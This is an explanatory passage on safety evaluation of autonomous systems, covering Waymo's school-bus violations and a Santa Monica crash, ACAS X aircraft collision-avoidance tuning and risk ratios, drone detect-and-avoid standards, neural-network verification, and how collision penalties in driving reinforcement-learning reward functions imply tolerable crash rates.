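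The two constraints give different results for the school buses. The evidence that Waymo has shifted risk onto children is weak. Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers would have had, and none of its known passes of stopped school buses injured anyone. Children at bus stops may be worse off while other pedestrians are safer, but with no injuries from these passes, the crash data cannot show whether they are.

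The case for negligence is much stronger. A reasonable driver who had already stopped for the bus would not then drive on just because the bus seemed to be in the way. In Atlanta, a reasonable driver might not have seen the lights from the side street, but would probably have recognised a stopped school bus with children getting off and waited. The January event in Austin is less clear because the car sent a query to a human assistant, who gave the wrong answer, but a company can be negligent in how it trains its assistants or designs their screens.

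In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman notes that the December recall did not fully fix the problem, and he expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### The cost of delay

The usual reply to demands like Koopman and Widen's is that waiting for a better driverless car also kills people. Kalra and Groves (2017) made this argument for RAND in *The Enemy of Good*, which compared allowing driverless cars onto the road when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The report simulated 500 possible futures that varied in how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve. Over about 30 years, early introduction saved at least as many lives as waiting in all the conditions explored, and in some it saved more than half a million.

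A rough calculation seems to partly support this reply in Austin. Waymo's published figures imply about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than with human drivers. Suppose its Austin fleet drives 200,000 miles a week, a third of them during the hours when the school district wanted the cars off the road. If human drivers drove those miles instead, there would be about 0.2 more injury crashes a week. At 1.5 illegal passes a week, about one pass in seven would have to injure someone for the pause to prevent as many injuries as it caused. If the rate were that high, there would be about a 1% chance of seeing no injuries in the 29 passes that Austin and Atlanta had documented by late January, yet none of them caused one.

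The calculation is crude because it assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by a human and counts a bruise in a minor crash the same as a child run over beside a bus. It still gives Waymo a reasonable argument against taking the whole fleet off the road for eight hours every school day.

But Waymo could have done something other than continue service unchanged or suspend it. The software fault arrived in an update, so the company could have gone back to the previous version, which had the same low crash rate as far as anyone knows. It could also have kept cars away from streets where buses were stopping, or programmed them to stay still until the bus had left. Most of these measures would have added a few minutes to a trip. Waymo introduced the original feature because its robotaxis had been getting in the way of other vehicles, and it would have had to weigh these measures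 against that problem, but a robotaxi that blocks a bus for a minute does much less harm than one that hits a child.

Kalra and Groves compared using driverless cars now with using better ones years later. Their result is a good reason not to ban Waymo for passing school buses, but it gives almost no reason to let Waymo keep passing them. The California DMV's order is also narrower than a full ban. It covers only freeways, leaving Waymo free to operate on other streets, where most of the benefit presumably arises.

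Mawakana has said she believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies are transparent about safety. She may be right about a crash that no careful driver could have avoided, but her claim is much harder to believe if the car had just driven past a school bus's stop arm. A backlash after such a death could delay driverless cars for years, which is the kind of delay that worries Kalra and Groves.

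### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, the day the NTSB opened its investigation into the school-bus incidents, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and quickly crossed the road in front of that car. The robotaxi was coming the other way at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. It braked but hit her with its front right side. She got up, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

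In this case, Waymo wanted people to look at the single event. The company said that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

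This is a reasonable-driver standard, and if the model is right, Waymo's car easily met it from the moment the girl appeared. The crash would probably also be excusable under Mobileye's rules. It is less clear whether the car met the EU's rule for hidden pedestrians, because it slowed from 17 to 6 mph, a reduction of about 18 km/h, just short of the required 20.

However, the comparison starts too late to settle whether the car drove carefully. The modelled driver is in "the same situation", so presumably also travelling at 17 mph when the girl appears. A careful driver might have been going more slowly, because it was drop-off time at a school and a line of stopped cars could hide a child. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

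A small difference in speed would have mattered. With constant braking, the distance needed to slow from one speed to another is proportional to the difference between their squares. The robotaxi therefore had enough room to stop completely from

√(17² − 6²) = √253, or about 15.9 mph

At 15 mph, the car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had braked just as hard over the same distance. A neighbouring zone with a 15 mph limit ended about 40 feet before the point of impact. The calculation assumes she would have appeared at the same distance from a slower car, which nobody can know. But it suggests that the choice of speed before she appeared may have mattered as much as the car's quick reaction.

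Waymo defended itself with its overall record after the school-bus violations, and after this crash by comparing its car with a human driver in the same situation. Both are legitimate evidence, but a company can pick whichever looks better once it knows what happened. A regulator could prevent that by deciding in advance which standard applies to each kind of event, and how many seconds before impact the comparison with a human driver must begin.

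## Aircraft collision avoidance built from event costs and judged by rates

An airliner's last protection against hitting another aircraft is a system that detects nearby traffic and tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off. For about 30 years this has been the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which projects both flight paths forward in straight lines and applies many hand-written rules. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), looks up its advice in a table computed from the costs of different events. The approach comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where Kochenderfer (2010) proposed balancing the cost of alerting pilots against the cost of a collision.

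These costs work like the penalties in reinforcement learning, but they are not the safety requirement. Standards bodies and regulators judge the system by how many near collisions and alerts it produces in simulated encounters, and the designers adjust the costs until those results are acceptable.

### How ACAS X chooses its advice

ACAS X assigns its largest penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It assigns smaller penalties to alerting the pilots, strengthening an alert ("descend faster") and reversing one ("climb" after "descend").

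Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain how the designers turn these costs into advice. The airliner version describes a situation with five quantities: the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous alert, and the time until the two are dangerously close horizontally. A probabilistic model then predicts what may happen next, assuming that the other aircraft accelerates up or down at random and that pilots take a variable time to respond.

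The computer then uses dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment of closest approach. For each situation, it adds the immediate cost of each possible alert to the expected cost of what could follow, and stores the totals in the table. In flight, the system chooses the option with the lowest total.

Suppose another aircraft is climbing towards an airliner's altitude and may level off below it. This invented example assigns a penalty of 10 to an alert and 1,000 to a near mid-air collision. The system can alert the pilots 25 seconds before closest approach or wait until 15 seconds before.

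The calculation starts with the later decision. If the other aircraft has levelled off by then, there is no danger and the expected cost is 0. If it is still climbing, the chance of a near mid-air collision is 50% without an alert and 2% with one:

no alert: 0.5 × 1,000 = 500

alert: 10 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 30

The system should therefore alert, at an expected cost of 30. At 25 seconds, there is an 80% chance that the other aircraft will level off. An immediate alert would reduce the chance of a near mid-air collision to 0.1%:

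wait: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 30 = 6

alert now: 10 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 11

Waiting carries a lower penalty, so the system issues no alert at 25 seconds. The real table behaves similarly when two aircraft are at nearly the same height, because a few more seconds may make it clear whether the other aircraft will pass above or below.

Sensors never measure the situation exactly, so ACAS X weights the costs of several possible situations by their probabilities, whereas TCAS uses a single best estimate.

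The table can also recommend no alert when a collision is imminent. Katz and colleagues give a simplified example in which it is too late to avoid the collision by climbing or descending, so an alert would only add its own cost. A rule such as "always warn the pilots of an imminent collision" would forbid withholding the alert.

### What a higher collision cost does

If the designers raise the cost of a near mid-air collision from 1,000 to 10,000, the later alert has an expected cost of 210 instead of 30. Waiting at 25 seconds then has an expected cost of 0.2 × 210, or 42, compared with 20 for an immediate alert. The system therefore alerts in every encounter of this kind instead of one in five.

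The usual measure of safety is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In the example, 10% of encounters would end in a near mid-air collision without the system.

| Cost of a near mid-air collision | Encounters with an alert | Near mid-air collisions | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | None | 10% of encounters | 1 |
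| 1,000 | 20% | 0.4% of encounters | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0.1% of encounters | 0.01 |

The higher cost reduces the risk ratio by three quarters and produces five times as many alerts. But any cost between about 21 and 2,667 would give the same results as 1,000, so someone who knew only the cost would have to simulate the system to tell how safe it was.

### Nine rounds of tuning

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how the designers tuned the airliner version of ACAS X nine times in fifteen months. In each round they chose the costs, calculated the table and simulated the same encounters with ACAS X and TCAS. They listed what ACAS X did badly and changed the costs that caused it. They aimed for ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. FAA slides describe a partly automated version of this loop, in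 which analysts periodically interrupt a computer search to revise the objective.

The designers estimated the risk ratio from millions of encounters generated with a statistical model based on nine months of American radar data. To assess alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters from 21 busy areas around airports.

The first version reversed its alerts nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still did not resolve the conflict. The designers raised the cost of a reversal and gave any further reversal in the same encounter an infinite cost. No reduction in collision risk can outweigh an infinite cost, so the system of penalties now in effect included an absolute ban on further reversals.

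| Measure | ACAS X after nine rounds, compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 59% lower (1.48% against 3.60%) |
| All alerts | 59% fewer |
| Disruptive alerts to climb or descend | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | 65% fewer |
| Alerts to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 53% fewer |
| Strengthened alerts | 6% more |

Elsewhere in the paper, Holland and colleagues put the reduction at 50% for alerts and 68% for reversals. The designers accepted the increase in strengthened alerts because ACAS X starts with the mildest alert that is likely to work and strengthens it only if necessary.

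ACAS X could improve on TCAS in both safety and alerts because it makes better use of uncertain information. But once its logic table is optimal for the model, changing the event costs can't reduce both the predicted risk and the predicted cost of alerts. The designers then have to decide how many extra alerts a lower risk ratio is worth.

The risk ratio also counts near mid-air collisions that the system induces the same as those it fails to prevent. For every 10,000 near mid-air collisions that would happen with no system, about 148 would happen with ACAS X. In about 81 of these, the aircraft would have passed safely if the system had done nothing. Holland and colleagues say that induced events usually get more attention in the analysis, although the designers examined both kinds.

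The replayed encounters came from a programme that monitors TCAS alerts. They are good evidence that ACAS X removes many of those alerts, but they presumably exclude situations where ACAS X would issue an alert and TCAS would not.

Results for a later version were similar. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X issued 52% fewer alerts than TCAS in the same set of encounters (121,267 versus 252,656) and 46% fewer reversals. RTCA accepted ACAS X as a standard in September 2018. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, added ACAS X to its international standards in March 2022, according to ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 91 to Annex 10, Volume IV* (2022).

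The same kind of tuning is possible when a policy learns by trial and error. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) used an optimiser to adjust the rewards of such a system, and some methods adjust a penalty automatically during training.

### Why unnecessary alerts can cost safety

Holland and colleagues report that more than 80% of TCAS alerts in the American monitoring data occurred during normal operations. About half came from encounters between aircraft using a normal vertical separation of 500 feet. If two aircraft approach head-on in level flight with that separation, TCAS always alerts and ACAS X does not.

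In *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Riedel (2025) gives three reasons why such alerts can be dangerous. Pilots who receive many alerts may start to ignore them, an aircraft that leaves its planned path may disturb other traffic, and a manoeuvre away from a harmless aircraft can cause a collision. There is evidence for the first reason in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, where Smith (2013) says that TCAS alerts so frequently during approaches to parallel runways that pilots often switch off its instructions to climb or descend.

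In the worked example, the higher collision cost gave a risk ratio of 0.01 on the assumption that pilots always respond. Suppose that five times as many alerts lead them to ignore 5%. The chance of a near mid-air collision is then

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% = about 0.6%

and the risk ratio is 0.06. The lower collision cost, with a ratio of 0.04, would be safer if pilots still responded to all of its rarer alerts. The higher cost stops being worthwhile once pilots ignore about 3% of alerts. A simulation that assumes the same response however often the system alerts would not show this.

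Riedel's example of a collision caused by an alert is the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. Two airliners were at the same altitude, and a controller told one to descend. TCAS issued a climb alert to that aircraft and a descend alert to the other. The first crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided. The alerts were warranted, since the aircraft were already in conflict, but the aircraft would not have collided if TCAS had not issued the descend alert.

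This is also why one risk ratio is not enough. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) gives three for TCAS version 7.1: 1.59% when both aircraft have TCAS and both crews follow it, 9.61% when one crew does not, and 12.29% when the other aircraft has no system. All three come from the same rules, so a manufacturer that published only the first would report a risk ratio about one-eighth of the third.

### Standards for unmanned aircraft

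An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board to look out for other traffic, so it needs a detect-and-avoid system. ACAS X has two versions for this purpose, ACAS Xu for larger aircraft and ACAS sXu for smaller ones. Both can advise turns as well as climbs and descents, because drones often climb too slowly to rely on vertical manoeuvres alone.

| Standard | Aircraft | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
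| ASTM F3442 | Drones up to 25 feet across, flying below 100 knots at low altitude | Risk ratios that any system must meet |
| RTCA DO-365C | Unmanned aircraft above 55 pounds | When the system must alert and when it must not |
| RTCA DO-386 | Larger unmanned aircraft | ACAS Xu |
| RTCA DO-396 | Smaller unmanned aircraft | ACAS sXu, with risk ratios from F3442 |

*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) gives ICAO's limits for collision-avoidance systems as 0.18 when the other aircraft has no such system and 0.04 when it does. It also reports that F3442, a standard from the American organisation ASTM, sets a limit of 0.18 against aircraft that transmit their position. The limit is looser if the drone has to find the other aircraft itself. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) reports that the standard's 2020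 edition set it at 0.30 for crewed aircraft without ADS-B, the radio system that broadcasts an aircraft's position.

A drone that barely met the second limit would still have 30% of the near mid-air collisions it would have had with no system. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance* defends the figure by comparing it with how well pilots of crewed aircraft avoid one another by sight. In its simulations, a drone that met the standard would be at least as safe. That result depends on how well pilots see other aircraft, which researchers measured in flight for ASSURE's FAA-sponsored project *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2025).

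DO-365C applies to keeping a comfortable distance from other traffic and leaves last-second avoidance to a separate system. It requires an alert in one zone, prohibits alerts in another, and permits them in a zone between the two. These per-event requirements directly limit unnecessary alerts, which a risk ratio does not limit.

A company can reduce a risk ratio without writing down any costs. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for an Amazon drone to choose which direction to move to avoid a crewed aircraft. The first moves the drone directly away from the point where the other aircraft is expected to be at its closest. That point is uncertain because the drone's cameras measure direction much more accurately than distance. The errors mostly lie in the plane that contains both aircraft's directions of flight, so the second method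 moves the drone away from that plane. In simulation, the second method had a substantially lower risk ratio.

The drone may leave its route by only a few tens of metres, so the result depends on what counts as a failure. If it moves 40 metres sideways from a direct collision course and the aircraft pass at the same height, it avoids the collision but still has a near mid-air collision by the usual definition, which includes passes at that height within 500 feet (about 150 metres). Callari and colleagues count a collision or any pass closer than a chosen distance as a failure.

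The usual definition can also make a system look better than it is. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance* uses a probability of 0.0006 to 0.001 that a near mid-air collision with a drone is an actual collision. Suppose 1,000 near mid-air collisions would include one actual collision, and a system prevents 700 of the 1,000, all at the edge of the zone. Its risk ratio is 0.30 even though it has prevented no actual collisions.

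### How often encounters occur

The airliner rule in section 25.1309 limits failures per flight hour, but a risk ratio says nothing about hours. To get a rate, an assessor also needs to know the exposure:

near mid-air collisions per hour = encounters per hour × chance of one in each encounter without the system × risk ratio

The risk ratio can fall while the rate of near mid-air collisions rises. Suppose that a drone without any avoidance system would have 10 near mid-air collisions per million hours, all with aircraft that are hard to detect. A system with a risk ratio of 0.30 reduces them to 3. The operator then adds routes that bring another 40 potential near mid-air collisions per million hours, all with aircraft that broadcast their position. The system prevents 95% of these, leaving 2. The rate has risen from 3 to 5 per million hours, but the risk ratio has fallen to 5/50, or 0.10.

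MIT Lincoln Laboratory found a similar contrast when it compared its model of American air traffic with a European one. The American model gave lower risk ratios for TCAS but more near mid-air collisions overall. Its encounter rate is 0.0163 per flight hour, or about one encounter every 61 flight hours.

F3442 deals with exposure by restricting where it applies. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), the 2025 edition, expects a drone to encounter crewed aircraft no more than once in four days on average. If the drone flies day and night, if one encounter in 20 would become a near mid-air collision without the system, and if one in 1,000 of those is an actual collision, a risk ratio of 0.30 gives

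1/96 × 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.001 = about 1.6 × 10^-7 collisions per hour

The safety of a system that meets the standard therefore depends on someone checking that the drone flies only where encounters are rare.

Exposure matters for crewed aircraft too. Katz and colleagues put the rate of mid-air collisions at about one per 650 million flight hours for jet airliners and one per 4 million for small private aircraft in the United States, about 160 times the airliner rate. TCAS reduces the risk by a factor of about 62 when both aircraft have it and their pilots follow it. Even if every airliner encounter met those conditions, TCAS would leave a factor of more than 2.6 unexplained. Air traffic control probably accounts for much of the rest, because it keeps many airliners from coming close to each other.

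### Checking a neural network on every input

The tables for ACAS Xu are large because its advice on turns depends on distance, bearing, relative heading, both speeds, the previous alert and time. To save memory, researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the tables. An early set of 45 small networks needed less than 3 megabytes, compared with about 2 gigabytes for the tables. But the networks only approximate the tables, and they could give bad advice in situations that no test has covered.

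In 2017, Guy Katz (not the Katz of the 2025 review) and colleagues published Reluplex, a method for checking whether such a network satisfies a property for every input in a region. A typical property might be that the network never advises that no action is needed when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The region contains infinitely many combinations of distance, angle and speed, so testing cannot cover them all.

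Reluplex uses the fact that each of a network's 300 internal units outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units are at zero, the whole network is a linear function, and a computer can determine exactly whether any input in the region breaks the property. The units have 2^300 possible combinations, far too many to try one at a time, so Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. Unless it runs out of time, it either finds an input that breaks the property or proves that none exists. It proved most of the properties it was tested on and found inputs that broke others.

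Each property is a per-event requirement. Suppose a network gives the wrong advice in one in a billion simulated encounters. A run of a million encounters would have only a 0.1% chance of including the error, and its effect on the risk ratio would be negligible, but the formal check would still reject the network. Conversely, a network that always advised climbing would satisfy the rule "advise an upward manoeuvre when the other aircraft is below", but would have a very poor risk ratio against aircraft above.

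A property of this kind covers only the network's advice, and following that advice might still not keep the aircraft apart. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) therefore checks networks against the situations in which each alert is safe, using a simplified system based on an early ACAS X prototype. Such a proof still depends on assumptions about how the aircraft move. The aircraft can collide even when the network satisfies every property if the pilot responds later than the model assumes or the sensors give the wrong position.

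ACAS Xu as standardised in DO-386 uses lookup tables. Katz and colleagues write in their 2025 review that neural networks trained to copy such tables were one of the first uses of neural-network verification, which researchers have since applied to many other safety-critical systems. They expect that certifying aircraft systems with neural networks will require new regulatory processes. A network that copies a finished table may be one of the easier cases to certify, because its training fits within the limits of the draft standard ARP6983/ED-324 and its designers can compare it with the table. A policy trained directly by trial and error would have no such reference, and Katz and colleagues warn that these training methods are often brittle and need careful tuning to be safe.

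## What crash rate does a collision penalty accept?

The designers of ACAS X adjusted their event costs until the system did well enough in simulated encounters. Researchers who train cars by reinforcement learning also have to decide how many points to deduct for a collision. Whatever penalty they choose, some number of completed trips makes up for a crash. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021; later published in *Artificial Intelligence*) calculates that number for published reward functions, the formulas that award and deduct the points. The article is now mainly of historical interest, since the papers it reviews date from 2017 to 2020.

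Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers and examined ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its training problem, so they wrote to the other papers' authors for the missing details. They could then do the calculation for all but one of the ten, in which a collision appeared to be impossible.

### When a crash scores more than staying parked

For each of the nine, Knox and colleagues estimated the total reward for a completed trip, a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and a car that stays parked.

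| Task | Points lost for a collision | Crash halfway | Staying parked | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, 2017 | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Racing game, 2018 | None | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| City driving, 2018 | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway, 2019 | 10 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| City driving with a motion planner, 2020 | 50 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
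| City driving along a precomputed path, 2020 | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Intersection, 2018 | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | 2,326 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(The article's appendix gives −516 for the crash in the crowd. The value here follows from the reward formula and matches the article's final result.)

In the first seven rows, the car that crashes scores more than the parked car. Knox and colleagues say that the racing game should not be judged by real-world safety standards, but the other six tasks represent road driving. The 2017 reward function gave one point per metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for total damage, so wrecking the car lowered the score by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. In the roundabout task, a car at its best speed earned about 49 points a second, so the penalty for a collision equalled the points earned in a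 fifth of a second of driving.

In all seven cases, completing the trip scored at least twice as much as crashing, so these totals do not mean that the cars learned to crash on purpose. A crash ended the trip, and the incentive to avoid one came mostly from the reward the car would then miss. The scoring gave no incentive to refuse a trip that was certain to end in a crash.

A car can score higher by crashing if it loses points while waiting. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car stuck behind an obstacle. If the car loses 1 point for each second it waits and 100 points for a collision, which ends the trip, it loses fewer points by driving into the obstacle than by waiting more than 100 seconds.

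### The indifference point

The last two reward functions in the table do score a parked car above a certain crash. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. If p is the probability of completing a trip, this indifference point is where

score for parking = p × score for a completed trip + (1 − p) × score for a crashed trip

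At that value of p, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash. It also drives half of the trip on which it crashes, so

kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Suppose that a completed 10 km trip scores 100 points, parking scores 0 and a trip with a crash scores −1,000. Then

0 = 100p − 1,000(1 − p)

so p is 10/11 and p/(1 − p) is 10. The indifference point is (10 + 0.5) × 10, or 105 km per crash. A crash costs ten times what a trip earns, yet a car that crashed every 110 km would be only slightly better than a parked one, and any car that crashed less often would be better still.

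Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. To raise the indifference point to 800,000 km, the designer would have to make a crash score about −8 million:

(800,000/10 − 0.5) × 100 = 7,999,950

A limit on deaths would require an even larger penalty. The EU's indicative figure of 10^-7 deaths per hour equals one death per 300 million km at an average speed of 30 km/h, so a fatal crash would have to score about −3 billion.

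The result also depends on trip length. If a 1 km trip also scored 100 points and a crash scored −1,000, the indifference point would be one crash per 10.5 km. A designer who rewards arrival regardless of distance therefore tolerates more crashes per kilometre on short trips.

Knox and colleagues found an indifference point of 0.11 km per crash for the intersection task and 1.02 km per crash for the crowd task. They compared these with a rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, made by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that estimate. Under the strictest, the one for the crowd task, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager before parking became the better choice.

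The 1.02 km figure depends heavily on the score for staying parked. In the crowd task, a car loses 1 point a second, and Knox and colleagues stop counting after two minutes. If they had counted for ten minutes, the indifference point would have been 0.14 km. If a car that never set off scored 0, even a completed trip at −31 would be worse than parking, and no crash rate would be low enough. The comparison with human drivers is also rough, because the crowd course was only 40 metres long and many minor collisions are never reported to the police. The finding about the other seven is more robust because all of their crash totals are above zero, so a guaranteed crash would score higher than staying parked even if there were no penalty for waiting.

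### What the test does not predict

The indifference point is the highest crash rate at which driving still scores as well as not driving. It doesn't predict the crash rate after training, because training searches for the highest score, and a car that crashes less usually scores more.

In the example with 10 km trips, suppose the car has learned a policy that crashes once in 1,000 trips, or about once in 10,000 km. It could halve that rate by driving more slowly, but would lose 1 point per trip. Each avoided crash is worth 1,100 points, because the car avoids the 1,000-point penalty and earns the 100-point reward. Slowing down would therefore gain 0.0005 × 1,100, or 0.55 points per trip, which is less than the 1 point lost. The best policy keeps its current speed, and its crash rate is almost 100 times lower than the rate at the indifference point. If driving more slowly lost only 0.1 points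 per trip, the best policy would slow down and crash half as often under the same penalty.

The crash rate after training also depends on how well the car has learned to drive, since even a very large penalty cannot keep a car from hitting a pedestrian it fails to see. Knox and colleagues' test is still useful for finding reward functions under which a dangerous car scores higher by driving than by staying off the road.

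### Why a large penalty can teach a car not to move

A car that starts learning from scratch crashes often. If it crashes on every second trip, its average score in the example is −450 when a crash scores −1,000, and about −4 million when a crash scores −8 million. Parking scores 0, so in both cases the car can improve its score by staying parked. It then gets no more practice and never becomes good enough to score above 0 by driving.

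Knox and colleagues point out that the car has correctly learned that it isn't yet safe enough to drive. They suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as driving improves. In the example, driving is worthwhile as long as the points lost in a crash are less than 100 times the number of completed trips per crash:

| Completed trips per crash | Largest loss that keeps driving worthwhile |
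|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 80,000 | 8 million |

Once the penalty reaches its final value, the earlier leniency no longer affects which policy is best. A developer could also start from a policy that already drives fairly well, which would allow a higher penalty from the beginning. Knox and colleagues did not test either idea, and they list learning from a properly strict reward function as future research.

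Raising the penalty gets harder as the car improves. At one crash per 800,000 km, a simulated drive of 1.6 billion km would contain only 2,000 crashes, and a single crash at −8 million would outweigh tens of thousands of ordinary trips. The designer also has to decide when to raise the penalty, and constrained training automates this by comparing the number of incidents with a limit.

### Rewards that stand in for safety

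A collision penalty gives the car little information about what it should have done several seconds earlier. Designers therefore add rewards for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, which is called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in 13 of the 19 papers, with two more arguable cases. The reward functions encouraged cars to stay in the centre of the lane, steer straight, overtake, keep away from other vehicles or avoid changing lanes.

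Such rewards can make a car less safe. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. In the highway task, overtaking earned 0.5 points and changing lanes cost 0.25, so 40 overtakes with one lane change each offset the penalty for one collision. In the city task with a motion planner, a car earned 7.5 points a second when no other vehicle was within 20 metres, which offset the 50-point collision penalty in less than 7 seconds. The designers presumably meant this distance reward to help prevent collisions.

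Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. One such form gives points for getting closer to the destination and deducts the same number for moving away. A car that drives in a circle gains nothing, but without the deduction it could circle forever and collect points on every lap. Eight of the ten closely examined papers used shaping, and none of the eight separated the shaping rewards from the true objective or discussed a guarantee that shaping would leave the best policy unchanged.

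Other reward functions use time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, and deduct more points as it gets shorter. The car then loses points before it crashes, and a near miss scores lower than a safe trip. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining such a measure with a collision penalty that reflects how severe the crash is and who is hit. But a car travelling one metre behind another at the same speed has no closing speed, so it would lose no points for time to collision even though it could not stop in time if the car ahead braked. A penalty based on Mobileye's following distance would cover this case, but Abouelazm and colleagues knew of no leading reinforcement-learning method that used Mobileye's rules in its reward.

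### How designers chose the numbers

Knox and colleagues heard from the reward designers for eight papers. In all eight cases, the designers had trained a car, watched it drive, and adjusted the reward by trial and error until they were satisfied. This explains why the penalties were so small, since a designer who sees a car refuse to move has an obvious reason to lower the penalty. It also means that the penalties may suit only the training method and simulator the designer used. Abouelazm and colleagues found that a hand-set collision penalty is often hard to interpret.

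Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, which would at least give the penalty a basis. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure agencies use to weigh costs against small reductions in the risk of death. If a 10 km trip is worth $20 more than staying at home, 580,000 trips offset one death, and the indifference point is one death per 5.8 million km. RAND's figure for American drivers in 2013 was one death per 148 million km or so. By this measure, a car would be worth running even if it killed people at 25 times the rate of human drivers.

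That is the worst rate at which the car would be worth running, and a well-trained car could do much better. But the calculation suggests that even a carefully justified penalty would be a poor substitute for a limit on deaths.

### Apple's self-play driver

In self-play, a car learns by driving among copies of itself. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple used this method to train a policy over 1.6 billion km of simulated driving (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). Their simulator, Gigaflow, placed up to 150 road users in each world and controlled them all with the same neural network.

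A vehicle earns 1 point for reaching its goal or a waypoint on the route. A collision costs

α + 0.1 × speed in metres per second

where the simulator picks α at random between 0 and 3 for each vehicle at the start of each run. A collision at 10 m/s therefore costs between 1 and 4 points. The penalties for leaving the road and for crossing a stop line at a red light also vary at random. Each vehicle's own penalties are among the network's inputs, so a single policy learns a range of driving styles, and a user can later choose a cautious one by setting the penalties high. The vehicles do not know one another's penalties and have to cope with drivers they cannot predict.

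In a long test with α set to 3 for every vehicle, the cars averaged 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, before a collision or a departure from the road.

On a 1 km trip with one goal, the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is 4 points. If the crash ends the trip and the smaller rewards are left out, the indifference point is (4 + 0.5) × 1, or 4.5 km per crash. The measured distance is more than 600,000 times longer. Avoiding a collision usually sacrifices little reward in this simulator, and the policy received an enormous amount of training. The researchers also discarded about 80% of the training data, mostly from uneventful driving, much as Feng and colleagues did.

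Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they use a range of α so that the traffic includes drivers from very aggressive to very conservative. That is a good reason to vary the penalty, but they do not derive its size from a tolerable crash rate.

The researchers limited red lights in the training simulator to 10 seconds instead of relying on the penalty alone. A future reward loses 0.1% of its value for every 0.3 seconds of delay, so waiting a minute at a light reduces a one-point goal just beyond it to about 0.82 points. If the red-light penalty were below 0.18, a car would earn more by driving through. The researchers report that the policy also waits at the longer lights it sometimes meets in other simulators.

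### How far the simulated record carries over

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give the human figure of 829,000 km per police-reported crash for reference, but their simulated 3 million km comes from much easier conditions. All 50 vehicles in each simulated world used the same policy and the same cautious settings. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion and made vehicles appear slightly larger than they were, which left a margin for error. No vehicle was shorter than 2 metres, so nothing in the traffic was the size of a pedestrian. They acknowledge that they worked only in simulation and largely left out the problem of perceiving the surroundings.

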